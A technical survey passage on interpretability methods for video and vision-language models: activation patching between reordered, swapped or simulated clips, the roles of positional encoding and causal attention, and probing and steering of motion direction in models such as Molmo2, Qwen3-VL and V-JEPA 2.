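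The researchers photographed 13 pairs of household objects in two layouts, swapping the objects' left and right positions. They paired each layout with two instructions, one to pick up each object, which gave 52 inputs. They combined these inputs in three ways. In the example below, the target input has an apple on the left, a banana on the right and the instruction to pick up the apple. Each of the last three columns shows where the robot should reach if a patch transfers only one kind of information.

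| Comparison | Source input | Layout | Requested object | Location to reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Objects exchanged, "banana" | Right | Right | Left |
| B | Same layout, "banana" | Left | Right | Right |
| C | Objects exchanged, "apple" | Right | Left | Right |

No single comparison can identify what a patch has transferred. In comparison A, for example, the arm goes to the right whether the patch copies the layout or the requested object. But each kind of information produces a different pattern of results across the three comparisons.

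Because the output is a movement instead of a word, the researchers measured how far the patch shifted the arm's path towards the other object:

E = (p_patched − p_target) · (p_other − p_target) / |p_other − p_target|²

Each p is a list of the arm's positions over time, and p_other is the arm's path when the instruction names the other object in the target scene. E is 0 if the patch has no effect in the direction toward p_other and 1 if it shifts the path all the way. E works like recovery, except that its reference is a run on the target scene, which isn't always the source run. The researchers tested every pair in both directions with eight random seeds and made more than 775,000 patches.

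Copying image tokens early in the vision-language model produced the pattern expected for layout, with E close to 1 for the more important camera. Copying the noun in the instruction produced the pattern expected for the requested object. When the banana was on the left in the source scene and on the right in the target scene, copying the word "banana" sent the arm to the right, so the word carried the object's identity and not its location.

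In later layers, copying text tokens changed where the arm reached even when the instruction was the same in both runs, as in comparison C. The text tokens therefore contained the location of the requested object. In MolmoAct2, copying just four text tokens at layer 18 (the noun, the full stop after the task and two instances of "the") had 89% of the effect of copying all of them. In π0.5, image tokens also came to contain this location, because they can attend to the instruction. Image tokens in the other two models can't, so copying them in comparison B had no effect.

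The action expert receives information from every layer of the vision-language model, but a few layers had most of the effect. In MolmoBot, replacing what the action expert received from layer 24 alone gave an average E above 0.5 in comparisons B and C, and doing the same for three adjacent layers gave almost 0.7. In comparison A, where the location to reach was the same in both runs, no single layer or group of three shifted the path by more than 0.022 in any model. This suggests that the action expert mainly receives the location, not the layout or the name of the object. Patching the other layers together still had some effect.

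They then trained versions of MolmoBot in which the action expert received information from only three of the 36 layers. These used 33% less computation and succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 simulated trials, compared with 46.9% for the original. After the same amount of further training, a version that used only layer 24 succeeded in 44.5% of trials, while one that used only layer 12 succeeded in 17.8%. On a real robot arm, a restricted version of π0.5 succeeded in 67 of 100 trials and an unrestricted one in 64.

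The researchers argue that these results partly make up for testing only the first moment, since the restricted models also had to grasp and place objects. However, these models were trained with the restriction and could have learned to work within it. Their success shows that a few layers are enough for the whole task, but not that the original models use the same layers once the arm is moving.

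## Reordering the frames of one video

A researcher can also make a pair from a single video by reversing its frames, shuffling them or exchanging two segments. This needs no editing tool. Both inputs contain the same frames, so they have the same objects, lighting and image quality, and produce the same number of tokens on the same grid.

The two inputs contain the same frames in different orders. The same time slot therefore usually shows a different moment in each input, and the tokens there differ wherever something has moved. Copying one frame's tokens between the runs transfers everything in that frame, as well as its place in the order.

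The model's answer also has to depend on frame order. Rahman tested this by comparing accuracy with ordered and shuffled frames on TempCompass, a set of 1,580 multiple-choice questions about 410 short videos.

| Question about | Points lost by shuffling, Molmo2 | Points lost by shuffling, Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| How something changes | 37 | 37 |
| Order of events | 33 | 30 |
| Direction of movement | 14 | 12 |
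| Speed | 5 | 1 |
| Which action occurs | 1 | 1 |

For the last two kinds of question, there would be almost no gap for patching between ordered and shuffled frames to recover. Speed questions don't depend on frame order, but they do require several frames, since both model families scored 11 points higher on the full video than on a single frame.

Reversing a video can give a question about order a definite new answer. For example, a background that turns from pink to blue in the original turns from blue to pink in reverse. Shuffling the frames often leaves such a question with no correct answer, so a shuffled video resembles a noisy image, in which information is missing.

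### Separating frame order from position

Reversing a video in the usual way changes both the sequence of frames and the positional encoding, the two carriers of order described in the last section. Rahman separated them in seven models from three families (Qwen3-VL, Molmo2 and PerceptionLM), using an intervention that Shi, Long and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Causality Matters*. The table shows the conditions for a four-frame clip.

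| Condition | Frames, in sequence | Position given to each | Answer if the model follows the sequence | Answer if it follows positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Forward | Forward |
| Backwards video | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Reversed | Reversed |
| Conflict | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | Reversed | Forward |
| Mirror conflict | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | Forward | Reversed |

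In the conflict condition, frame 4 comes first in the sequence but keeps position 4. This order can still matter because most language models use causal attention, which lets each token draw only on earlier ones. Frame 3 can draw on frame 4, but frame 4 can't draw on frame 3. Rahman reordered only the frames that each model had actually sampled, so no event could disappear between samples.

### Scoring both possible answers

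Most studies of reordered video check only whether the model still gives the original answer. *CIRCUITPROBE* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) compared three kinds of reordering on questions that each model had answered correctly for the unaltered video. One version of LLaVA-OneVision kept 97% of its answers when nearby frames were swapped, 79% when the frames were in random order and 54% when they were reversed. For Qwen2.5-VL, the figures were 90%, 89% and 79%. Reversal may change the most answers because it confuses the models, or because they correctly report what happens in the reversed video. Checking only for the original answer cannot distinguish these two explanations.

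Rahman scored each response against both the forward and the reversed answer. The next table gives the results for two tasks from TVBench, a benchmark designed so that models can't answer from a single frame. The model has to identify which way an object moves in the first task (232 questions, four options) and which scene changes into which in the second (184 questions, two options).

| Task and model | Backwards video: reversed answer | Conflict: reversed answer | Conflict: forward answer |
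|---|---|---|---|
| Movement, Qwen3-VL-4B | 62.9% | 60.8% | 5.6% |
| Movement, Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.9% | 65.1% | 4.7% |
| Movement, Molmo2-4B | 64.7% | 5.2% | 62.1% |
| Movement, Molmo2-8B | 60.3% | 7.8% | 67.2% |
| Scenes, Qwen3-VL-4B | 77.7% | 69.0% | 31.0% |
| Scenes, Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.2% | 68.5% | 31.5% |
| Scenes, Molmo2-4B | 78.3% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Scenes, Molmo2-8B | 78.3% | 14.7% | 85.3% |

All four models usually described the backwards video correctly. In the conflict condition, Qwen3-VL kept giving the reversed answer, while Molmo2 switched to the forward one. The two conditions show the same frames in the same sequence and differ only in the positions, so the positions caused Molmo2's switch. Positions also had some effect on Qwen3-VL, since the 8B model gave the reversed answer to movement questions 14 percentage points less often in the conflict condition than for the backwards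 video.

Rahman repeated the test on TempCompass, which includes reversed copies of 95 videos with separately written answers. For questions about how something changes, Molmo2-4B gave the forward answer 97% of the time under conflict and the reversed answer 1% of the time. Qwen3-VL-4B also favoured the forward answer, by 58% to 35%. Many of these questions can be answered from one frame, which looks the same when the video is reversed, so the apparent contradiction with the TVBench result may not be real.

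Among questions that the model answered correctly from the full video but not from a single frame, the preference disappeared. Qwen3-VL-4B gave the two answers equally often (71 questions), and the 8B model gave the reversed answer 24 points more often (76 questions, 95% interval from 1 to 45). Molmo2-4B gave the forward answer every time. The mirror conflict, which kept the frames in order but reversed their positions, confirmed the difference between the families. Molmo2-4B was right 31% of the time and Qwen3-VL-4B 87%.

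Molmo2's design probably explains much of its behaviour. Its image tokens can attend to one another in both directions, so their order in the sequence matters little once each frame carries its own position. For these tokens, the conflict input is close to the original video with its frames listed in a different order. Some sequence information remains because the text tokens still use causal attention and a printed timestamp comes before each frame.

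### Patching an ordered run into a shuffled one

Rahman used activation patching to find where a model's processing of shuffled frames can be repaired. The source was the ordered video, and the target was the same video with its frames shuffled. The patch replaced all the image tokens at chosen layers of the language model, but not the text tokens or the positions.

The result depends on which frame's activations go into which slot. With a shuffled order of 3, 1, 2, the target's first slot holds frame 3. Copying from the same slot in the ordered run puts frame 1's activations there. Matching by frame instead copies frame 3's activations from the third slot of the ordered run into the first slot of the target.

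At the first layer (layer 0), copying from the same slot restores the ordered input, while copying from the same frame changes nothing. This is because the model applies position information later, inside attention, so a frame's vectors are the same whichever slot it occupies, at least if the vision encoder processes frames separately.

Rahman must have copied activations from the same slot, because patching layer 0 returned accuracy exactly to its level on ordered frames in all three Molmo2 models and both PerceptionLM models. The paper's wording is inconsistent on this point. Its formula copies from slot π(j) to slot j, and according to its supplement, slot j of the shuffled input holds frame π(j), so together they describe copying between matching frames. But the paper also states that each patched token receives "the activation it would have had in the unshuffled run".

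Full recovery at layer 0 is therefore a check that the patching code works, and doesn't show where the information is held.

Qwen3-VL fell 1.5 points short after the same patch. The extra features it passes from its vision encoder to the early layers of its language model were still shuffled. Patching all three layers that receive these features recovered the remaining 1.5 points. The features mattered more on TVBench's movement questions, where patching layer 0 alone recovered only 53% of the lost accuracy in the 4B model and 64% in the 8B model.

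Patching only the upper half of the layers is more informative about the models. Recovery in the table is calculated from the reported accuracies rather than logit differences.

| Model | Ordered | Shuffled | Upper half patched | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-4B | 72.8% | 54.5% | 69.3% | 0.81 |
| Molmo2-8B | 73.0% | 54.5% | 69.9% | 0.83 |
| Molmo2-O-7B | 71.8% | 54.7% | 57.0% | 0.13 |
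| Qwen3-VL-4B | 70.3% | 56.8% | 65.5% | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8% | 57.0% | 69.5% | 0.74 |
| PerceptionLM-1B | 63.2% | 52.8% | 57.7% | 0.47 |
| PerceptionLM-3B | 67.4% | 52.7% | 53.1% | 0.03 |

In the upper half of the layers, every image token holds its value from the ordered run, so any remaining damage must come from text tokens that received information from the shuffled frames in the lower half. Most of the information about order apparently reaches the text in the upper half in Molmo2-4B, whereas almost all of it arrives in the lower half in PerceptionLM-3B. The depth at which it arrives isn't fixed by the design, since Molmo2-O-7B differs sharply from the other two models in its family.

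Rahman also tried to repair the shuffled input without patching, by giving each frame its original position. This restored nearly all the lost accuracy in Molmo2-4B and 8B, but only about 30% in Qwen3-VL and 20% to 30% in PerceptionLM. Qwen3-VL and PerceptionLM use causal attention, so each frame's representation still depended on the frames before it in the shuffled sequence.

Qwen3-VL uses two-frame tubelets, so shuffling individual frames also changes what each tubelet contains. To test whether this mattered, Rahman shuffled the tokens after the vision encoder instead. Accuracy changed by less than a point, so shuffling seems to lower accuracy by changing the order in which frames reach the language model.

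### A clean state with reversed positions

In another experiment on Qwen3-VL, Rahman kept the frames in order but reversed the positions assigned to them. Accuracy fell from 70.3% to 65.5% in the 4B model and from 73.7% to 67.5% in the 8B model. Rahman then replaced the image tokens entering layer 3 with exact copies from the normal run. Accuracy didn't change in the 4B model and rose by only 0.6 points in the 8B model.

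RoPE acts inside attention at every layer, so from layer 3 on, the patched model had correct vectors but the positions were still reversed. These later layers were enough to cause essentially all of the loss.

A probe was trained on normal runs of the 4B model to identify each frame's place in the order, then applied to the patched vectors. Guessing would have been right about 10% of the time.

| Entering layer | Normal run | Reversed positions | Reversed positions, clean state at layer 3 |
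|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 22% | 27% |
| 4 | 35% | 20% | 25% |
| 8 | 47% | 15% | 16% |
| 20 | 84% | 18% | 18% |

Rahman concludes that the model builds its representation of order across the middle layers, so the clean vectors at layer 3 contained little of it to preserve. According to the paper, the model never builds this representation when the positions are reversed. The probe results don't fully establish this, because a probe trained on normal runs could also fail if the model had built a representation that follows the reversed positions.

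Results from Molmo2-4B make this plausible. When shuffled frames kept their original positions, a similar probe identified each frame's original place 31% of the time, compared with 42% in a normal run. A probe for the frame's new slot did no better than chance. The model's representation of order apparently followed the assigned positions.

Rahman holds that RoPE also prevents patching from settling whether a model follows the sequence or the positions. In the backwards and conflict conditions, the same frames occupy the same slots, so the vectors entering the language model are identical. Only the positions differ, and they aren't part of the activations that a patch copies, so patching between these two runs at layer 0 would change nothing. Patching later layers could show where the model represents its conclusion about order, but attention would still use the target run's positions. The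 evidence that Qwen3-VL and Molmo2 rely on different carriers therefore comes from their answers.

### The case for causal attention

Shi and colleagues had concluded more generally, from similar interventions, that Qwen2.5-VL-7B gets frame order mainly from causal attention, with little help from the positional encoding. They tested the model on TempCompass with eight frames per video, which it merges into four time steps. Reversing only the positions lowered the probability of the correct answer by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points, depending on the question format. Reversing the frames while each kept its original position lowered it by up to 15.5 points.

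They traced how information moves through the model by blocking attention in five layers at a time. Stopping frames from attending to earlier frames lowered scores most near layer 10, by 4 to 6 points. Stopping the question's tokens from attending to the frames lowered scores most near layer 15. Scores usually fell by less than 2 points when those tokens could attend to only the last frame, but fell by more than 8 on multiple-choice questions when they could attend to only the first. Information from the whole video seems to collect in the last frame before moving to the question.

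They measured only the probability of the original answer. A fall of 15 points could therefore mean that the model answered according to the reversed sequence or that the conflict disrupted its processing. Rahman's results on the newer Qwen3-VL favour the first explanation, because that model gave the answer that fits the reversed sequence.

Rahman presents Molmo2 as a counterexample to Shi and colleagues' account because it gave the same answers when its frames were reversed as when they ran forward. This shows that the account doesn't hold for every video model, but Shi and colleagues were explaining models with causal attention, which Molmo2's image tokens don't use.

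PerceptionLM is harder to reconcile with their account. It uses causal attention throughout, but under conflict the 1B model gave the forward answer 72% of the time and the reversed answer 19%, and the 3B model gave them 71% and 22% of the time. Causal attention makes the sequence available to a model but doesn't ensure that the model relies on it.

The kind of RoPE may matter too. PerceptionLM and Molmo2 number their tokens in a single series, while Qwen3-VL gives each image token separate coordinates for time, height and width. Rahman suggests that single-series numbering and two-way attention both make a model rely more on positions. The three families were also trained differently, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of either.

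### Are reversed videos too unnatural?

Few training videos run backwards, so a model might respond to the strangeness of a reversed video instead of its order. The backwards condition, in which frames and positions agree, partly addresses this objection. Qwen3-VL and Molmo2 gave the reversed answer to 60% to 79% of the movement and scene questions in this condition. These models can therefore process reversed videos, and their behaviour differs under conflict because the frames and positions disagree.

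In another control, Rahman moved the printed timestamps along with the reversed frames. The paper describes this as a case where every signal agrees, but the timestamps now count down, which is a clue to the original order. The two 8B models still gave the reversed answer to between 53% and 80% of questions, depending on the task, so this clue did not override the rest of the input.

Reversed videos are still harder. The seven models scored 19 to 33 points lower on the 95 reversed clips in TempCompass, played as ordinary videos, than on the originals. For six of the seven, 59% to 75% of the wrong answers matched the original direction, compared with about 37% if the errors were random. One clip is a construction time-lapse in reverse, which looks like a demolition, but the models reported construction.

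*Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, by Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026), reports the same bias in free descriptions. Models often described reversed and shuffled clips as normal forward events, for example saying that a candle was melting when it was visibly re-forming. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 91% of spatial anomalies, such as inserted objects, but only 31% of temporal ones, such as shuffled frames and cuts. People detected 97% of the temporal anomalies.

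This bias can't explain Molmo2's switch to forward answers, because the conflict and backwards conditions show the same frames in the same order. The bias is also too weak, since by itself it produced forward answers on about 30% of reversed clips, while Molmo2-4B and 8B gave them about 97% of the time under conflict. PerceptionLM-1B, the one model without a measurable forward bias, still gave the forward answer 72% of the time.

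The bias raises the same concern for patching as the blue banana does, because the original and reversed videos differ in plausibility as well as frame order.

Reversal can also change when the useful evidence appears. In TVBench's movement videos, objects often enter the frame and slow down, so most of their motion comes early. Reversing a clip puts that motion near the end, and Qwen3-VL-8B seems to rely on late frames. It identified the direction in 79% of reversed clips but only 38% of the originals.

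Rahman recommends questions that meet three requirements:

- Reversing the video changes the correct answer in a fixed way, and the new answer is among the options.
- The model needs the order of the frames to answer.
- The event looks plausible in both directions.

Playing a video backwards often works for questions about colour changes, scene changes and simple movements, because the correct answer reverses too. "From A to B" becomes "from B to A", and "up and to the left" becomes "down and to the right". Everyday actions are less suitable. When asked which of two actions came first or last, Qwen3-VL gave the correct answer for the backwards video only 55% to 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Questions about speed, or about how many times something happens, usually have the same answer whether the video plays forwards or backwards.

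### Exchanging two windows of a clip

A researcher can avoid backwards motion by swapping whole segments. Events inside each segment still run forward, and the main oddity is an abrupt cut at its edges. *SyncRA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test whether audio-visual models can match a spoken phrase to the scene it accompanies.

One study chose four windows of equal length from each of 100 videos, each window containing one spoken phrase and a distinct scene. It then swapped windows 1 and 3, and windows 2 and 4, in the sound, the video or both. The question was always which of four scenes is visible while a given phrase is spoken. Swapping only the sound or only the video changes the answer, while swapping both keeps each phrase with its original scene.

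The released version of Qwen3-Omni answered correctly on all four versions of a clip for only 13% of the phrases. Ordinary fine-tuning on video questions raised this to 34%, and SyncRA, the training method Xu and colleagues propose, raised it to 62.5%. SyncRA makes the model's average sound and video vectors more similar when they come from the same moment and less similar when they come from different moments in the same video.

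They used patching to compare the two fine-tuned models. The target was a clip from the test, and the source was the same clip with its video windows swapped. If the original shows a kitchen during the phrase and a garden in the partner window, the source shows the garden during the phrase. The sound is identical in both. They ran 400 patches, from 50 videos with four phrases each and two pairs of versions. For each model, they analysed only the cases it had answered correctly without patching, which left 215 for ordinary fine-tuning and 289 for SyncRA.

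The patches copied activations from layer 4 to the last of the model's 48 layers. The effects are on the same scale as recovery.

| Activations copied | Ordinary fine-tuning | SyncRA |
|---|---|---|
| Video, both windows | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Video, window with the phrase | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Video, partner window | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Sound, window with the phrase | 0.32 | 0.46 |

Copying only the video tokens from the window containing the phrase flipped 83% of answers after ordinary fine-tuning and 93% after SyncRA. A patch this close to the input is expected to have a large effect, because it amounts to showing the garden during the phrase. The small effect of the partner window is more informative, because it shows that both models chose the scene by its timing even though the other scene was in the same clip. SyncRA's answers depended less on the wrong moment, though part of that difference could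 come from the different sets of cases that survived the filtering.

Copying the sound tokens also changed the answer, although the two clips have the same soundtrack. By layer 4 or later, these tokens must have picked up information about the scene on screen, so patching them also transfers visual information. Similarly, the tokens of Huang and Chang's unchanged square carried information about the rest of the drawing.

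Xu and colleagues also varied the layer at which they began copying the video tokens. Starting at layer 24 left about half of the effect in both models, and starting at layer 36 left almost none. The information that determines the answer has therefore left the window's video tokens by layer 36, so a researcher who patched only the last quarter of the network would wrongly conclude that these tokens don't matter.

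## Simulating videos that differ in one physical fact

A physics simulator can make a ball heavier or remove it while it is behind a screen, whereas reordering the frames of a video only changes when things happen. The researcher describes a scene in numbers (the objects' positions, speeds and masses, the camera, the lights), and the program computes the motion and renders it as video. To make the second video of a pair, the researcher changes one number and runs the program again.

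### Running the same scene twice

*A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026), a benchmark for video generators, contains 2,832 variants of simulated scenes. Each variant deletes, moves or resizes one object, or changes only its mass, and the simulator recomputes everything that follows. In the earlier domino example, a simulator would leave the later tiles standing without further editing.

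Changing a ball's mass leaves the first frame identical, because a heavy ball can look exactly like a light one. The videos differ only once the mass affects the motion, for example when the ball hits something. After that they can differ in many ways, so the effect of patching late frames may reflect the outcome instead of the mass, as with the dominoes.

*CRONOS* (2026) renders the same simulated event several times, changing only the camera viewpoint, the setting, the kind of object or its appearance. Some of these videos could serve as controls. If a component represents speed, copying its activations between videos of a red ball and a blue ball moving at the same speed should hardly affect the model's estimate of speed.

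Two renderings can also differ by accident. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of photorealistic physical events, includes extra renderings of five scenes with identical settings. Clouds and wind still move slightly differently each time, which people easily miss but which may affect a model. Like a null edit of a photograph, these copies can be used to measure how much of a patching effect could come from rendering alone.

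### Where the IntPhys clips part

Bordes and colleagues built on an earlier dataset, IntPhys. In *IntPhys 2019*, Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2018) based that dataset on studies of infants, who look longer at events that seem impossible. A model has to rate how plausible each clip is. In impossible clips, objects appear or vanish, change shape or jump from one place to another.

The clips come in sets of four. In one kind of set, a screen rises, hides the objects and comes down again.

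| Objects before | Objects after | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Possible |
| 2 | 2 | Possible |
| 1 | 2 | Impossible |
| 2 | 1 | Impossible |

The two possible clips together contain the same frames as the two impossible ones, so counting the objects at the end doesn't reveal which clips are impossible.

According to the IntPhys dataset's description, its possible and impossible clips differ for more than one frame. For example, one clip shows a single object throughout, and its counterpart shows that object becoming two. They start the same way, but after the screen hiding the object comes down, the second clip shows an extra object until the end. In a harder version, a second violation undoes the first, so the clips differ only in the middle. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) write in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* that the clips differ only at a single "breakpoint"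 frame, but the breakpoint is where they begin to differ.

This matters little for a probe trained on complete sets, but if a researcher patches between those two clips, an effect could come from activations that register either the extra object or the violation. Patching between the two possible clips could separate these explanations. The researcher would copy activations at the final frames from the clip with two objects throughout into the clip with one throughout. If the activations encode only the number of visible objects, the model should now rate the target clip as implausible, because one object has become two. If they encode that the clip is possible, its rating should stay the same.

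### A jump a third of the way through

Joseph and colleagues studied two kinds of video encoder. V-JEPA 2 was trained to predict its own internal representation of hidden parts of a video, and VideoMAE-v2 was trained to fill in the missing pixels. Neither outputs text, so the researchers trained a linear probe at every layer to tell possible IntPhys clips from impossible ones.

In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, the probe's accuracy jumped from about 50%, which is chance, to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the network. It peaked in the middle layers and then declined. The largest VideoMAE-v2 model showed a similar jump, but the smaller ones didn't show it reliably. The pattern was the same for all three kinds of violation. Probes that detected shuffled videos also improved at this depth, but probes for counting objects or classifying images didn't show the same jump.

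To find out which physical quantities become readable there, the researchers used Kubric, which combines a physics simulator with a renderer. They made 392 clips of a ball moving at constant velocity, with seven starting positions for each combination of eight directions and seven speeds. Another 280 clips showed a ball accelerating from rest. All the clips had 16 frames and the same overhead camera, light and floor.

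Probes could read speed and the size of the acceleration from early layers, but could read direction reliably only after the jump. Direction also became easier to read at this depth in CLEVRER, a set of simulated videos with several moving objects.

The Kubric clips are well controlled, but they aren't matched pairs. The program drew new starting positions for every combination of direction and speed, so a ball moving left and one moving right usually cross different parts of the floor. Making both balls travel the same path in opposite directions would fix this, but at constant speed the second clip would be the first played in reverse.

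### Blocking attention and steering direction

Joseph and colleagues also tested whether the layers around the jump need attention between nearby tokens. In these layers, they stopped each token from attending to tokens within a chosen distance in space, time or both, and spread its attention over the rest. The model divides the image into a 14 by 14 grid and the 16 frames into eight time slots. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in direction that a probe explains.

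| Attention blocked | Direction, R² | IntPhys accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Within 7 image patches | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Within 3 time slots | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Within 3 image patches and 1 time slot | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

Object recognition in still images hardly suffered, so the damage was fairly specific to tasks that involve time. The researchers conclude that direction and plausibility depend on the same local attention. However, blocking three time slots in each direction leaves a token only one to four of the eight slots to attend to, so calling the change local is questionable. Blocking one slot lowered IntPhys accuracy by just 1.9 points. The two tasks also responded differently. Blocking attention in time alone reduced the plausibility probe almost to guessing but left most of the direction information, while the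 combined block did the reverse.

The researchers then measured how many dimensions carry direction by training a probe, removing the dimensions it used from the activations, and repeating this on what was left until the probes failed. In the 24-layer V-JEPA 2, direction took up 66 to 136 of the 1,024 activation dimensions at layers 8 to 19. Speed took up 20 to 29 and plausibility 7 to 15. The dimensions for direction and plausibility overlapped no more than randomly chosen ones would.

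Controlling direction also required many dimensions. The researchers altered activations at layer 8 to make eight directions of motion all read as the same one, then checked the result with a separate probe trained on other clips. Before the intervention, that probe's readings were 82.9° from the chosen direction on average. Steering with up to five of the original probes left the error above 50°, while steering with 20 (40 dimensions) reduced it to 11.9°.

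Joseph and colleagues used probing, ablation and steering in these experiments, but didn't patch activations between paired clips. Their results show where a probe can read physical information and how to change that reading, but not which activations, if patched, would make V-JEPA 2 treat one clip as the other. *Probing the Latent World* (2026), another study of V-JEPA 2, lists as future work a test that shows the model paired videos with and without a collision.

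### How early and how compactly does V-JEPA 2 store direction?

*Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents* reports different figures for the same 24-layer model. It used 400 synthetic clips with eight directions of motion, and its probe identified the direction with 96% accuracy at layer 4 and 100% by layer 7. Joseph and colleagues found the sharp change between layers 7 and 8.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. Joseph and colleagues also found signs of direction in early layers, but scattered over many tokens and tied to particular places in the frame. A probe that averaged all the tokens could decode direction moderately well there. From layer 8 on, single tokens were enough, and a probe trained on one half of the frame began to work on the other. The two studies also used different clips, and sorting clips into eight directions is easier than estimating an angle. Direction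 may therefore be present by layer 4 and become available across the frame a few layers later.

Which tokens to patch depends on the layer. In early layers, the ball's own tokens are the natural ones to copy, but they may carry its location along with its direction. In later layers, many tokens carry direction, so copying one of them may do nothing.

The studies also seem to disagree about how compactly the model stores direction, though neither found that one or two dimensions were enough. *Causal State Variables* calls direction a state variable, which suggests something compact, while Joseph and colleagues argue against compact variables. Yet *Causal State Variables* found direction spread over 57% of the dimensions, or about 580, which is more than Joseph and colleagues counted. The two counts probably measure different things. A single vector in activation space can have a component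 along each of the 1,024 axes, so the number of axes involved can be much larger than the number of independent vectors.

The state-variable study also intervened on the activations, using three kinds of intervention and four matched controls. Removing the direction subspace at layer 7 had 43 times the effect of removing random directions. The ratio was 54 in the larger V-JEPA 2-H, but only 5.3 on Kinetics, a collection of real videos of human actions. These results are stronger evidence than a probe alone, but they don't show the effect of replacing the direction information with that from a matched clip.

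A ratio of 43 also depends on how much damage removing the random directions does. In 1,024 dimensions, this is usually little, because a random direction carries little of the activations' variation. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026), which connects V-JEPA features to a language model, used a stricter control. It removed the dimensions that respond to playing a clip at twice the speed, and compared this with removing a random subspace with the same energy. Accuracy on new combinations of speeds fell from 98.9% to 65.7%, but only to 97.2% for the control. The dimensions came from real clips, and removing them also lowered accuracy on TOMATO, a benchmark of real-video questions, from 50.9% to 46.4% (49.9% for the control).

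### Starting a different future with one patch

Liu and Chen (2026) came closer to patching between simulated pairs, though their model received numbers instead of video. In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, they trained a small recurrent network to predict two discs moving and colliding in a box. The network keeps a running state of 192 numbers and updates it at each step.

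The two simulations in each of Liu and Chen's pairs are identical until a chosen moment, when only one disc's horizontal or vertical velocity changes in one of them. The discs then follow different paths in the two simulations. Liu and Chen recorded the network's state in both runs, subtracted one from the other and found the directions in which these differences mostly lie. They then fitted a simple map that predicts the required change in the network's state from the discs' current state and the new velocity. At test time, they added the predicted change once and let the network run for 12 steps with no further input.

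Four was the smallest number of dimensions tested that met the criteria for following the altered future. The method also passed the replication test on newly trained networks. But changing a disc's position the same way failed the specificity checks, so success with velocity doesn't guarantee success with other variables. The network had also trained on altered futures like the ones in the test, and it received positions and velocities directly. V-JEPA 2 has to infer these from pixels, which may be one reason controlling direction in it takes dozens of dimensions.

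Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, used a simplified form of video in which a program renders moving discs as a single row of pixels per frame. They edited a simulated disc's position and tested whether a matching change inside the model would produce the right next frame. Probes read the discs' positions and velocities well, but steering along the probes' directions failed. Replacing the model's state with one predicted from the simulator's variables worked. A probe's directions are therefore a poor way to predict what patching between two such clips would do.

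### Direction that doesn't reach the answer

Asking a vision-language model about motion can't always replace a probe. In *Which Way Did It Move?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many of these models can't say which way a single object is moving. They made videos of one drawn shape moving left, right, up or down over a plain background, and asked LLaVA-Video-7B to choose among the four directions. It was right 27.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best combination of prompting aids raised this only to 34.7%.

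The information was present at every stage they tested.

| Where the probe read direction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Output of the vision encoder | 99.8% |
| Image tokens entering the language model | 96.5% |
| Image tokens inside the language model (average) | 98.1% |
| Last token, where the answer forms (average) | 95.3% |

Lee and colleagues call this mismatch a direction binding gap. The last token carries the direction, but the model doesn't connect it to the matching option. They varied the order of the options, so the model couldn't learn that "left" always goes with the same letter. The model failed in the same way on open-ended questions.

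The usual logit difference would be almost useless for patching this model. If the model's answers to a left-moving and a right-moving clip were independent, it would get both right in about 8% of pairs, mostly by luck. In the other pairs, the two runs may give the same answer, so patching would have no gap to recover. A researcher could then conclude that no activations encode direction, although a probe can decode it almost perfectly.

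One solution is to use a model that answers correctly. After Lee and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video on 100,000 synthetic videos, its accuracy on the drawn shapes rose to 99.7%. When they converted the last token's vector into answer scores at each layer, the right option now emerged in the late layers. Patching this model could show how direction reaches the answer, but the training may have created that route. Ordering the options differently in the source and target would also show whether a late patch transfers the direction or the chosen letter. If "left" is option A in the source and option C in the target, transferring the direction should produce C, while transferring the letter should produce A.

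Another solution is to read the result with a probe, as long as the probe comes after the patch. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) shows why the order matters. Alam steered a 12-layer VideoMAE model towards "impossible" on IntPhys by adding the weights of a layer 5 probe to the activations, and used the same probe to measure the effect. Steering at layers 0 to 5 changed 25% of the probe's classifications, and steering at layers 6 to 11 changed none. Alam concludes that the effect is specific to the earlier layers, but a change after layer 5 can't affect a probe at layer 5, so steering the later layers would have scored zero whatever its effect on the model. Steering at layer 5 was equally certain to succeed, because it pushed the activations along the direction that the probe measures.

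For models trained to predict video, prediction error is a more natural output. This error, a measure of the model's "surprise", should be larger when an object vanishes than when it stays. Bordes and colleagues point out that if two clips differ only in the event that breaks the laws of physics, the difference in surprise can be attributed to that event. A patching experiment could use this difference in place of the logit difference, without an added classifier.

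*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) measured surprise while adding noise to one block of layers at a time in WAN, a video generator, across 180 plausible scenes. In the smaller version of WAN, noise had the most effect in the early blocks, especially around blocks 3 to 5 of 30, but noise in later blocks also had an effect. According to the paper, the blocks where physical information is easiest to read aren't necessarily those that most affect the output.

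### From simulated to realistic footage

Lee and colleagues trained only on drawn shapes over plain backgrounds, then tested how well direction transfers to increasingly realistic videos. They replaced the shapes with cutouts of real objects, the backgrounds with photographs, or both, and also used three sets of real videos. The last column adds DeltaDirect, their training method, which makes the image tokens carry a stronger signal of how the object moved between frames.

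| Test videos | Guessing | Before training | After training | With DeltaDirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
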